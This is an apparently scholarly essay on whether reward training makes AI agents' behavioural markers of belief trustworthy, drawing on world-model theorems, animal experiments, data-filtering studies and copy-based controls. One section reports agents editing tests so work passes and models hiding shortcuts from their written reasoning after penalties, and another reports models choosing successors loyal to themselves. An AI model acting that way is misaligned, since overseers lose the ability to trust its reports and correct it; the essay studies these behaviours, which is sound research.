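Reward training could make markers of belief more trustworthy than imitation does, because an agent usually has to respond to the facts to succeed. It could also make them less trustworthy, because it favours anything that earns reward, including a convincing show of good reasoning. Which of these happens depends largely on what the agent is rewarded for.

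### What earns the score

An *outcome reward* depends on what happens in the environment, such as whether a repaired program runs. A *judged reward* depends on a person's or model's opinion of what the agent produced. A *marker reward* is given for behaviour that observers take as a sign of belief, such as if a developer gave the agent a point each time it stopped pursuing a lead.

Suppose training uses 100 faulty programs, each with a log that points to the payment code. Half of the logs are current, and the fault is where they point. The other half date from last year, and the fault is elsewhere. One agent reads the log's date and stays in the payment code only if the log is current. Another always leaves the payment code and writes that the log was out of date. Each agent repairs the program if it looks in the right place. The judge reads the agent's explanation but never opens the log.

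| What earns a point | Agent that reads the date | Agent that always leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 100 | 50 |
| The judge finds the explanation convincing | 100 | 100 |
| The agent leaves the payment code | 50 | 100 |

The outcome reward favours agents that respond to the date, the marker reward favours agents that ignore it, and the judged reward treats both alike. So if an agent later leaves the payment code because of an old log, we should ask which reward it was trained on. An agent that ignores dates is less likely to survive training on the outcome reward, so after that training, leaving is better evidence that something in the agent represents the log's age.

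These rewards are less distinct in practice. A judge who opened every log would reward much the same behaviour as the outcome does. An outcome reward can also distinguish between agents as poorly as a judge who doesn't check the logs. If 95 of the 100 logs were old, the agent that always leaves would repair 95 programs, so training would do little to favour reading the date. Outcome reward improves a marker of belief only if the thing the belief is about varies across the training tasks.

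### Success without an audience

A mimic resembles what it imitates because of how some receiver reacts to the resemblance. Testing whether a program runs involves no such receiver. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that one animal may imitate another just to repeat its success at a hard task, and they don't count this as mimicry. Similarly, an agent that drops an outdated lead because doing so tends to produce working programs doesn't seem to be engaged in mimicry.

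Judged reward reintroduces a receiver whose approval shapes the agent's behaviour, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think that rewarding a language model for humanlike answers makes it more of a mimic. Most agents have had both judged and outcome rewards, on top of training on human text, which Schwitzgebel and Pober still regard as the main source of what current models can do. A single repair may therefore have several sources. The agent may call the log "stale" because of human writing and readers' approval, while its tendency to leave at the right moment may come more from outcome rewards.

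This objection weakens the gaming argument but doesn't defeat it. The copying explanation doesn't depend on a receiver, and an agent may have copied a habit long before any reward reinforced it. The objection mostly affects the incentive premise, that training favoured the marker whether or not the agent had the belief. When training rewards outcomes, it favours the marker only where the marker helps, so an agent that can't tell where it helps will earn less reward.

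Even a receiver can force a mimic to become more like its model. For example, predators that get better at spotting false monarchs put pressure on them to resemble real monarchs more closely. Checks on working software can't detect every difference between a mimic and its model, but a large and varied set of checks is harder to satisfy by appearance alone than a person reading a report is.

Natural selection and animal learning also favour success. Food strengthened the rats' lever pressing, and among the ancestors of chimpanzees, those that misjudged where to find food had fewer descendants. We don't usually take this as a reason to doubt that a rat's or a chimpanzee's actions show what it believes. Selection for success is a large part of why animals would have beliefs, since keeping track of its surroundings helps an animal cope with a wider range of situations. So if an AI agent's markers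 are worthless as evidence of belief, reward for success can't be the whole reason.

### What success at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical version of the idea that an agent must track the world to succeed in it. It shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query it can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

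The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and each action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent's goal and the history so far fully determine which action it picks.

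A goal is a chain of subgoals or a choice between several chains. For example, one chain is going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. The agent's *failure rate*, written δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a few of these goals.

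We can recover the *transition probabilities*, meaning how likely each next state is after each action in each state. Richens and colleagues call any sufficiently accurate estimate of these a world model. We recover them by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to find out that number from the robot's choices alone, without looking inside the robot or watching the door. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most r times in 100 pushes, or press a green button and then have the door open more than r times. When r is 10, green is the better bet, and when r is 90, red is. A robot that always takes the better bet will switch from green to red when r is about 70, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches.

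A robot that sometimes takes the worse bet switches less cleanly, so its choices leave a range of possible values. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door, with P = 0.7, this gives the following largest possible errors:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
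| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals with a thousand subgoals reveals the door's behaviour about as precisely as one that does nine-tenths as well on goals with a hundred. But for an event that happens once in a thousand times, the error in the estimate could be nearly five times the probability itself, even if the agent does nine-tenths as well as the best possible agent on goals with 101 subgoals. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have learned almost nothing about how often rare events happen.

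The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that only ever has to bring about a result immediately after its first action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues described a short-sighted agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probability of a given transition, so nobody could work out that probability from them. A rat that had learned only to press a lever when it saw one would be similar. It could do well for as long as pressing was the best response, without having any information about how the lever worked.

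The researchers also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered model. The model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate the theorem would suggest.

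The theorem concerns competence, however the agent acquired it, so an agent that had learned to meet every goal by pure imitation would encode the same information as one trained with rewards. Reward training matters because it can select directly for success at long and varied tasks, whereas an imitator's success depends on what its examples showed. Software repair departs from the theorem's assumptions because the agent sees only part of a large program at a time and other people may be editing it.

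### From a world model to a belief

Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's choices encode a model. They did not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything about what it knows. Similarly, someone with a map could work out from a railway timetable how fast the trains run, but the timetable has no beliefs about trains. Block's machine, rewritten to store the right action for every goal and history, would also satisfy the theorem. A representationalist would therefore want more evidence about how the agent produces its choices, whereas for a dispositionalist, being able to pursue so many goals successfully is already a good part of what belief requires.

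A transition probability also differs in kind from the beliefs in the earlier examples. It describes how doors behave in general, whereas the woman at the desk believes that a particular key is in a particular drawer. The agent can see everything in the theorem's environments, so there is no hidden key to have a belief about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random.

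Randomness makes the recovered model less precise, and too much of it can remove the guarantee. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons, then pushes the door as instructed. Without any information about the door, it wins at least half as often as the best possible robot. Cifuentes therefore requires a random agent's failure rate to be below one half. With that restriction, an agent can't use random choices to avoid encoding how its environment works.

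A further difficulty is that the method recovers how the environment really behaves, to within some error, while an agent's beliefs about the environment can be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same method would recover an agent's own view of the world if we assumed that the agent acts nearly as well as possible given that view. But this assumes that the agent has such a view, which is a large part of what we wanted to find out.

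Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make that assumption and ask how much behaviour then reveals. They treat a belief as any probability statement that follows from the agent's internal model. They also assume that the agent has learned the effects of its actions in the environment where observers watched it, which they think is reasonable if it was trained there by reinforcement learning. Even so, two agents with different beliefs can behave identically.

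Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of ordinary patients and B works for 60%, and the system knows this and how the results vary with blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at an improved level. Two models of the disease fit the data so far equally well. If the first is right, B will work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. If the second is right, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. We can't tell from the system's record with ordinary patients which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

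Watching the system in more environments narrows the possibilities, because fewer models fit everything it has done. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice it might make next. Even in familiar surroundings, behaviour leaves some beliefs completely open. For example, no record of decisions can establish whether the system thinks a patient would have done just as well had they belonged to a different group, which is one definition of treating the patient fairly. Behaviour does narrow down how much harm the system expects from a decision compared with an alternative.

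Bellot and colleagues also have to assume something about the system's goal. If the system pursues a different goal from the one its observers have recorded, and they know nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer what it will do elsewhere. Bennett made the same point about animals, whose beliefs we can work out only if we know something about their desires. This is a serious problem for agents trained with rewards, because the reward is often a poor guide to what the agent has learned to pursue.

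### Pigeons at the mirror

An animal can also produce a behavioural marker because someone trained it to. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees in places they could see only in a mirror. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks, and Gallup took this as a sign that they had a concept of themselves. B. F. Skinner, who wanted psychology to explain behaviour without referring to inner states, thought such tests were a poor way to learn about animal minds. He and his colleagues Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza tried to train pigeons to pass the test.

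Pigeons don't normally use a mirror to inspect themselves. According to Nautilus, Epstein, Lanza and Skinner spent ten days training pigeons to peck at blue dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find things they couldn't see directly. They then put a dot on each bird's chest and fitted a bib that hid it from direct view. The pigeons saw the dot in the mirror and pecked at the matching place on their chests. In their 1981 paper, which Nautilus quotes, the researchers concluded that nobody should credit the birds with self-awareness. Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the result.

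The pigeons had not learned from records of chimpanzees in front of mirrors, so this kind of gaming doesn't depend on copying. The experimenters came close to using a marker reward, because they divided the pattern that Gallup had treated as evidence into parts and rewarded each part. Natural selection never rewarded rats for the parts of the devaluation test, so reward for general success is less worrying than reward for the parts of a particular test.

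The pigeons had to combine two lessons to find the dot under the bib, much as rats do when they stop pressing a lever for spoiled food. Their behaviour still suggests that they got information about the dot's location from the mirror and used it to guide their pecks. That falls well short of a concept of oneself, but it is part of what having a belief about the dot would involve. Training can therefore make a marker poor evidence of one state but leave it useful as evidence of a more modest one.

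Developers of coding agents may do something similar without thinking about belief. They may reward an agent for reading a file's date before relying on the file, and for mentioning the date in its final report, because both are good practice. An agent trained this way might read and mention the date of every log, even when the log's age makes no difference. Its remarks about dates would then be weak evidence that it believed anything had gone out of date. If it used an old log to explain an old crash, that would be better evidence of what it believed, because neither habit would produce that choice.

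### Points for the wrong thing

Outcome rewards have their own weakness, because the check on success can be wrong. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests can sometimes edit the tests instead. If it does so after a long, sensible-looking search for the bug, an onlooker may conclude from the passing tests that the agent found it, even if the agent has no information about where it is.

If an agent often does this, a high score on a test of belief is weak evidence of belief until someone has checked how the agent got the score.

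Cheating isn't evidence that an agent has no beliefs. To edit the right test instead of fixing the program, an agent has to respond to how the scoring works, and a person who did the same would believe that the edited test would pass. The agent may have copied this trick from people's writing about gaming tests, but it still has to fit the trick to the particular check it faces. Cheating mainly makes it harder to tell which beliefs an agent has, because actions that seem to reflect beliefs about the fault in the program may reflect beliefs about the test.

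Penalties can do more damage than rewards to the evidence of a model's beliefs, especially to what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of what the model is doing. A statement that it will hard-code the expected answer is good evidence that the model is knowingly taking a shortcut. But if training penalises such admissions, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

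The second response makes the written reasoning look cleaner, but it also makes the absence of any mention of a shortcut weaker evidence that the model didn't take one, as some invented figures show. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model took a shortcut. Suppose also that the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken, and that it fails to mention 10% of its shortcuts before the penalty and 40% afterwards. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the probability that the model took one falls to about 9% (0.1 / 1.1) before the penalty, but only to about 29% (0.4 / 1.4) after it.

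A penalty can have this effect even when it applies only to the final answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in small artificial tasks, penalising a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning, or "chain of thought". This happened even when the omitted information mattered to the task. Developers have also accidentally applied training signals to the reasoning itself. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the company's second such accident.

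These cases involve what models write, and penalising an agent's words affects its other actions less. An agent that stops mentioning its shortcuts still has to open and change the files. Someone who compares the file changes with the written account may notice the difference. Smith and colleagues hoped for this advantage when they suggested that agents would be better subjects than chatbots. The advantage shrinks if training also penalises the visible actions, because the model can then raise its score by finding actions that the monitor doesn't recognise.

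### Whether reward adds anything new

All of this assumes that reward training changes an agent a good deal. If it only makes copied behaviour more frequent, it may do little to answer the copying explanation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared language models before and after reward training on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a large number of attempts.

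This is less surprising given the odds over many attempts. A model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reward training can raise the 2% to 90%, a large practical gain, without making any new problem solvable. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and had also made their attempts less varied. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with the two small models is consistent with this, because Llama gained much less from reward training than the other model until it had learned from examples to check its work and backtrack.

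Others disagreed. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model with rewards for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could do some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to counting every right answer as a success, because a model given hundreds of attempts will often reach one through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the reward-trained models did better than the originals. All these experiments used fairly small models from 2025 or before, so they don't set a limit on what reward training has added to today's agents.

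Some evidence from larger models addresses a different question, which is where their safety-relevant properties come from. Researchers at Google DeepMind were surprised to find that most of the properties they measured in Gemini seemed to come from its training on text and examples, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. One of their measures was how often the model cheated on a programming problem, a habit one might have expected to come from rewards.

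The dispute matters less for belief than it first appears. Suppose a copier opens one of three drawers at random. In ten attempts it will find the key at least once 98% of the time (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). By the measure Yue and colleagues used, it can nearly always do the task, although nothing in it depends on where the key is. Now suppose it can see someone put the key away, and reward training leads it to open the right drawer on the first attempt, wherever the key went. It has gained no new action, since it could already open all three drawers. But its choice now depends on where the key is, which is what we would look for in a creature with a belief about the key.

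## Controls on what the agent has learned from

An agent that drops an outdated log may do so only because it learned from people who did the same. The most direct way to find out is to train an agent without those people's examples. Developers can in principle remove any document from a model's training data because they can keep a copy of everything it learned from, whereas nobody has a full record of what a child has seen and heard. In practice, developers may not know which documents to remove, and the agent may need many of them to do the task at all.

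### An AI kept from talk about minds

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a test of consciousness that depends on withholding data from the AI. According to *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020), the AI has no internet access and communicates only through a chat terminal, and its developers keep it from learning much about consciousness or the brain. Researchers then ask it about ideas such as life after death or waking up in someone else's body. Schneider thinks people find these ideas easy because people are conscious. Even young children can follow *Freaky Friday*, a film in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. If an AI grasped such ideas easily without having read about them, the best explanation, on this view, would be that it was drawing on its own experience.

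But the AI has to know something to take the test. One of Schneider's sample questions asks whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, it needs to know what surviving is and have words such as "sad" or "afraid" for its reaction. A clever system might put together a convincing answer from those alone. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that developers would have to aim for an "epistemic sweet spot". The AI should know enough to talk sensibly about a film in which two people swap jobs, but so little about minds that it couldn't follow a film in which they swap bodies unless it was conscious.

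Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection, which they call the *audience problem*, would stand even if developers struck the right balance in what the AI learns from. People want such a test because they worry that some kinds of machinery could make an AI seem conscious when it isn't. If the AI passes, its answers will still have a mechanical explanation, perhaps that it linked deletion with death and death with sadness. People who already had that worry about this sort of machinery have no reason to change their minds, and people who didn't have it didn't need the test.

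The audience problem is less serious when the worry is that an agent copied its markers of belief, because withholding the source of the behaviour addresses that worry directly. If an agent set aside out-of-date information without ever having seen an example of anyone doing so, a person who doubted only because of possible copying should stop doubting. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that the test might satisfy someone whose worry was specific and of the right sort. It would not satisfy a representationalist who suspects that language models lack the right kind of inner state however they are trained.

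Developers could at least try to remove every mention of consciousness from a model's training data. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI credited this idea to Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, in a 2023 podcast. The paper suggests exploring it with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia has a long article on consciousness. Belief is even harder to remove, because people reveal their beliefs in almost everything they write about what anyone does. For example, a detective who releases a suspect after checking an alibi is doing much the same as a programmer who drops an old log. If developers removed every such passage, the model would have little left to learn language from.

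### What filtered models still do

Developers have had more success with narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such material did not fully teach them what the filter had removed.

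The same models could use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, so a test of belief could undo the filtering. If an agent has never read about outdated logs, a comment in the program it is repairing might still teach it about them. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as readiness to comply with harmful requests. Responding to discredited evidence looks more like a general tendency than a precise fact.

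In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text, from a training set and trained a model on what was left. They then told the model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between two actions. In one question, it is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. A model trained on the unfiltered text picked the option the researchers considered misaligned 45% of the time, and the filtered model picked it 31% of the time. Text about AI therefore accounted for some of the behaviour. The rest may have come from text about humans who protect themselves and seek power, but 31% need not reflect any learned tendency to misbehave, because a model that chose at random would have picked the misaligned option half the time.

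Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When the researchers left the discussion of AI in place and added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. Since such a small share of the data can change behaviour that much, a filter that misses a little of the relevant material may be a weak control.

Developers who filter training text by date don't have to judge each document by its subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, before anyone had written a computer program in a modern language. They put a few Python programs in its prompt and asked for new ones. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the function that decoded it by changing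 a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and similar models trained on web text did far better. But the model had no human record of Python programming to copy except the examples in its prompt.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date removes the closest examples of a behaviour but leaves more distant ones. If a model whose training text predates computer programming later learned to repair programs, and then set aside last year's log, it could not have copied this from programmers. It could still have learned it from other people, since a traveller in 1920 who noticed that a railway timetable was last year's would also have put it down and looked for a new one.

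A model can also learn from material produced after its cutoff date. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some of its training documents had the wrong date or later additions. Levine and colleagues also used a current model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers in training, and a smaller version trained this way began writing numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to keep out modern material. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from their scanned books, and taught their model to follow instructions with answers made almost entirely of words from passages written before 1914.

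Training only on old books made the model weaker. It answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Old books cover different subjects, and software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that these mistakes slow learning considerably. An agent this limited would fail many tests of belief for lack of skill, so its failures would not show that more capable agents pass by copying.

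### Searching for the behaviour in the training data

Searching a model's training data is much cheaper than training a new model. If researchers test an agent on a situation and find nothing like it in the data, copying seems less likely. They can search the data only for models whose developers publish it, such as Olmo 3.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for the questions in well-known tests. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They compared numerical representations of meaning to find the passages closest to each test question, then used a language model to check whether each passage set the same task in other words. Every problem in one set of short programming exercises had at least one such match, as did 76% of the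 problems in a harder set. Developers normally remove test questions by looking for shared strings of words or code, but the most effective of these methods would have removed only 6.5% of the matches.

A search for examples of belief would have to look beyond shared words and subject matter, since the traveller who stops relying on a timetable has neither in common with the programmer who notices the date on a log. Researchers would need to decide how abstract a similarity should count. They will find a very large number of matches if they count anyone who stops relying on a discredited source, but they may find none if they count only programmers who notice the date on a log, even though the agent learned the general lesson from travellers and detectives.

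Spiesberger and colleagues' own results show that an empty search of the training data proves little. They found nothing in Olmo 3's data that resembled the problems in a reasoning test called MuSR. They then trained the model on worked answers to 125 of the problems, half of the set. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those problems and on the half it had not trained on, so it had learned something about how to handle problems of that kind. The improvement did not extend to a related set of mysteries, although that set was so hard that the model was close to guessing throughout.

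Grammar offers a cleaner test, because researchers can identify every sentence that contains a given construction and remove it from the training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on text without a construction still generalised to it well. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), removing the direct examples had no consistent effect on what models learned, and it seemed to help them learn to form questions.

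In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified which sentences the models were learning from instead. They studied 15 points of grammar, including the rule that makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each point, they estimated how much every training sentence strengthened a small model's preference for the correct version. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

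The influential sentences were nearly five times as likely as random sentences to contain part of the construction's structure. A search by wording would not have found them, and removing sentences that shared words with the test items did less damage than removing the influential ones. An agent could likewise have learned to drop a bad lead from cases that share only the underlying pattern, in which someone relies on a source, learns that it is unreliable and looks elsewhere.

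Researchers might eventually use estimates of influence to trace an agent's behaviour to such cases. Dai and colleagues could check their estimates by retraining their models from scratch, because they used only about 2.4 million sentences and models roughly a hundredth the size of those O'Brien and colleagues trained. For a leading agent, one such check would cost as much as building the agent.

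### A puzzle-solver with no one to copy

Some agents learn from rewards alone, without human text or demonstrations, so if they show a marker of belief, they can't have got it by copying people. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied such an agent trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had practised for 250 million moves. Its designers had given it no separate model of how the game works and no planning procedure.

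The agent played as if it planned ahead, and the researchers looked for the plan in its internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on that activity for each square of the grid. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

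Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the agent was still computing. In one puzzle, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before it started, the probes' predictions of its later actions became more accurate.

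The researchers then changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally took the short one. They altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never step on, and the start of the long route as the direction it would go next. When they made this change in the agent's last layer, it solved the puzzle by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When they changed a box's planned route in the same way, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

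So training with rewards can give an agent internal states that represent what is going to happen and guide what it does, with no planner to imitate. This removes one argument for the copying explanation, that an artificial network could get such behaviour only from people. It does not show that a language-model agent plans in the same way, because a language model has also been trained on many written plans. The puzzle-solver is also too different from a language model to serve as a proper control group. We can't use a network that plays one game on a small grid to estimate how often a language model would show a marker if it lacked the belief. The same language-model agent without the human text would be a closer match, but it couldn't read its instructions.

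The agent can also see the whole Sokoban board, so there are no hidden facts for it to have beliefs about. The probes mostly detect what the agent is going to do, which is closer to an intention than a belief. A reward-trained agent would be a better comparison if it had to search for boxes it couldn't see, and if researchers sometimes gave it misleading clues about where the boxes were.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes going further by having groups of agents develop their own language, to see whether they come up with a word for something like consciousness. These agents would have no human words, so researchers would not have to find Schneider's sweet spot but would have to work out what the agents' words meant.

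### Copies of the same model

Researchers can't remove what a finished language model learned from human text, but they can hold it constant. A model is a file, so they can copy it exactly, give the copies different experiences, and compare them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends two such comparisons for testing claims that an AI system is anxious or depressed, and both apply equally well to belief.

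The first control is to compare the agent with an *identical copy* that did not go through the training in question. If the two behave differently over repeated runs under the same conditions, the training caused the difference. Animal researchers can't do this, because no two rats are exactly alike.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, isolated a single feature of training by comparing pairs of copies of a small language model. Both copies in each pair trained on the same series of answers in a simple game and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's came regardless of the answers. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on the answers later learned a new task faster. Because everything else was the same, Schulz could attribute the faster learning to the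 link between answers and rewards. The result doesn't establish that either copy believed anything about that link, but few animal experiments isolate a cause so precisely.

The second comparison is with a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or an account of the training in its prompt. Language models have read a great deal about how people react to events, so a description of an event may be enough to produce the reaction. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, researchers can't distinguish the effect of the training from the effect of reading about it.

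Being told something and living through it can affect people the same way on one measure and differently on another. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps, who taught three groups of people to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched someone else receive them, and the third was only told to expect them. All three groups sweated slightly more when they saw the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the first two groups still reacted, but the group that had only been told about the shocks did not.

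### An agent that learns to distrust a database

A hypothetical agent that answers questions about the stock in a warehouse can illustrate how the two comparisons work together. It can look up a figure in a database or send a robot to count the items on the shelf, which is slower and lowers its score by a fraction of a point. The database is accurate except for aisle 7, where half its figures are wrong. The agent earns a point for each correct answer, and nothing it reads describes the database as unreliable. After training, it nearly always sends the robot for aisle 7 and seldom does so elsewhere. It seems to have come to believe that the database is wrong about aisle 7.

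The table gives invented results for this agent and three copies of the model it started from. One copy had no training, and another trained with the same number of errors spread evenly over all the aisles. The third, the told copy, also had no training, but its prompt included a statement that the database is often wrong about aisle 7.

| Copy | Sends the robot for aisle 7 | Sends the robot for other aisles |
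|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 10% |
| Trained with errors in aisle 7 | 90% | 10% |
| Trained with errors spread evenly | 25% | 25% |
| Told about aisle 7 | 85% | 10% |

The copy with no training shows that training caused the agent's caution about aisle 7. The copy that met errors everywhere shows that the location of the errors mattered, so the agent wasn't cautious merely because it had practised using the robot. The figures also count against another possibility Schulz and Scheuber raise, that rewards may strengthen a character the model learned from text, in this case a suspicious stock clerk. Such a clerk would probably have checked the other aisles more often too.

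The told copy behaves almost exactly like the trained agent. Schulz and Scheuber would conclude that the experiment can't distinguish a state produced by training from one produced by a description. They add that such a match doesn't show the state is absent. That caveat matters more for belief than for anxiety, because being told something is one of the most common ways of coming to believe it. A new employee who was told about aisle 7 would start checking the shelves too. The match doesn't settle whether both copies believe the database is wrong or both are reproducing what people do about unreliable figures.

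Now suppose the told copy had sent the robot for aisle 7 only 10% of the time. Training would seem to have produced something that reading did not. Researchers would first have to check that the told copy can use a sentence like that, perhaps by telling it that the robot is out of order and seeing whether it stops sending the robot. Even if it can, the result would be fairly weak evidence because, as Schulz and Scheuber warn, reading and training may simply affect a model differently.

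The extra ingredient might also be a habit. Training could have connected the words "aisle 7" directly with sending the robot, as Thorndike thought rewards connected the sight of a box with a movement. To test this, researchers could tell the trained agent that someone has corrected the database, then give it more questions without revealing whether its answers are right. If the agent acted only from habit, it would keep sending the robot. If it stopped sending the robot for aisle 7, it would have combined what it learned from its own mistakes with what it had just read, much as the rats combined two lessons about their food.

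Told copies cost little to run, but none of the studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed, including Schulz's own, had used one. Making one requires the version of the agent from before the training, which usually only the developer has if the agent is commercial. The prompt must also describe the training, which may run to millions of steps and be far too long to include in full, and a summary might leave out whatever made the difference.

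All four copies in the warehouse also started with the same human text, so comparing them can't show what that text contributed. The model may well have learned from it to stop trusting a source after repeated errors. But no one had written about this database, so the trained agent must have learned from its own results that the aisle 7 figures were the ones to distrust.

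## Controls on how the test is designed

Researchers who study a finished agent can't change what it learned from, but they can choose the situations they test it in. Many tests of belief use situations in which an agent would act the same way whether it held the belief or had only copied a human habit. For example, it would set aside a year-old log in both cases when the fault is in this year's program. Better tests use situations in which the belief and the copied habit would lead to different actions.

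### Situations that separate belief from habit

Asking why last year's program crashed creates such a situation. Suppose an agent that believes the log is from last year would use it 70% of the time, and an agent with only the habit would use it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 7. If the probability that the agent has the belief starts at 0.2, a pass raises it to about 0.64 and a failure lowers it to about 0.08. The copied marker in the earlier example raised it only to 0.22, even though believers nearly always showed the marker. So one test can give much better evidence than another even if believers fail it more often.

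The 10% figure assumes that the agent copied only the habit of dropping old logs. It might have copied a more general habit, such as picking the source that suits the question, in which case it would use the old log as readily as an agent that held the belief. A critic can explain away any pass by proposing a more general habit in this way. Researchers can guard against this by writing down in advance which habit they suspect and what it would lead the agent to do.

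If a critic extends the copying explanation to cover everything the agent would do in any situation, the critic is describing a perfect copier of human behaviour, which purely behavioural theories count as a believer. Representationalists disagree, but no choice of test situation would settle that dispute.

### How a state gets into a model

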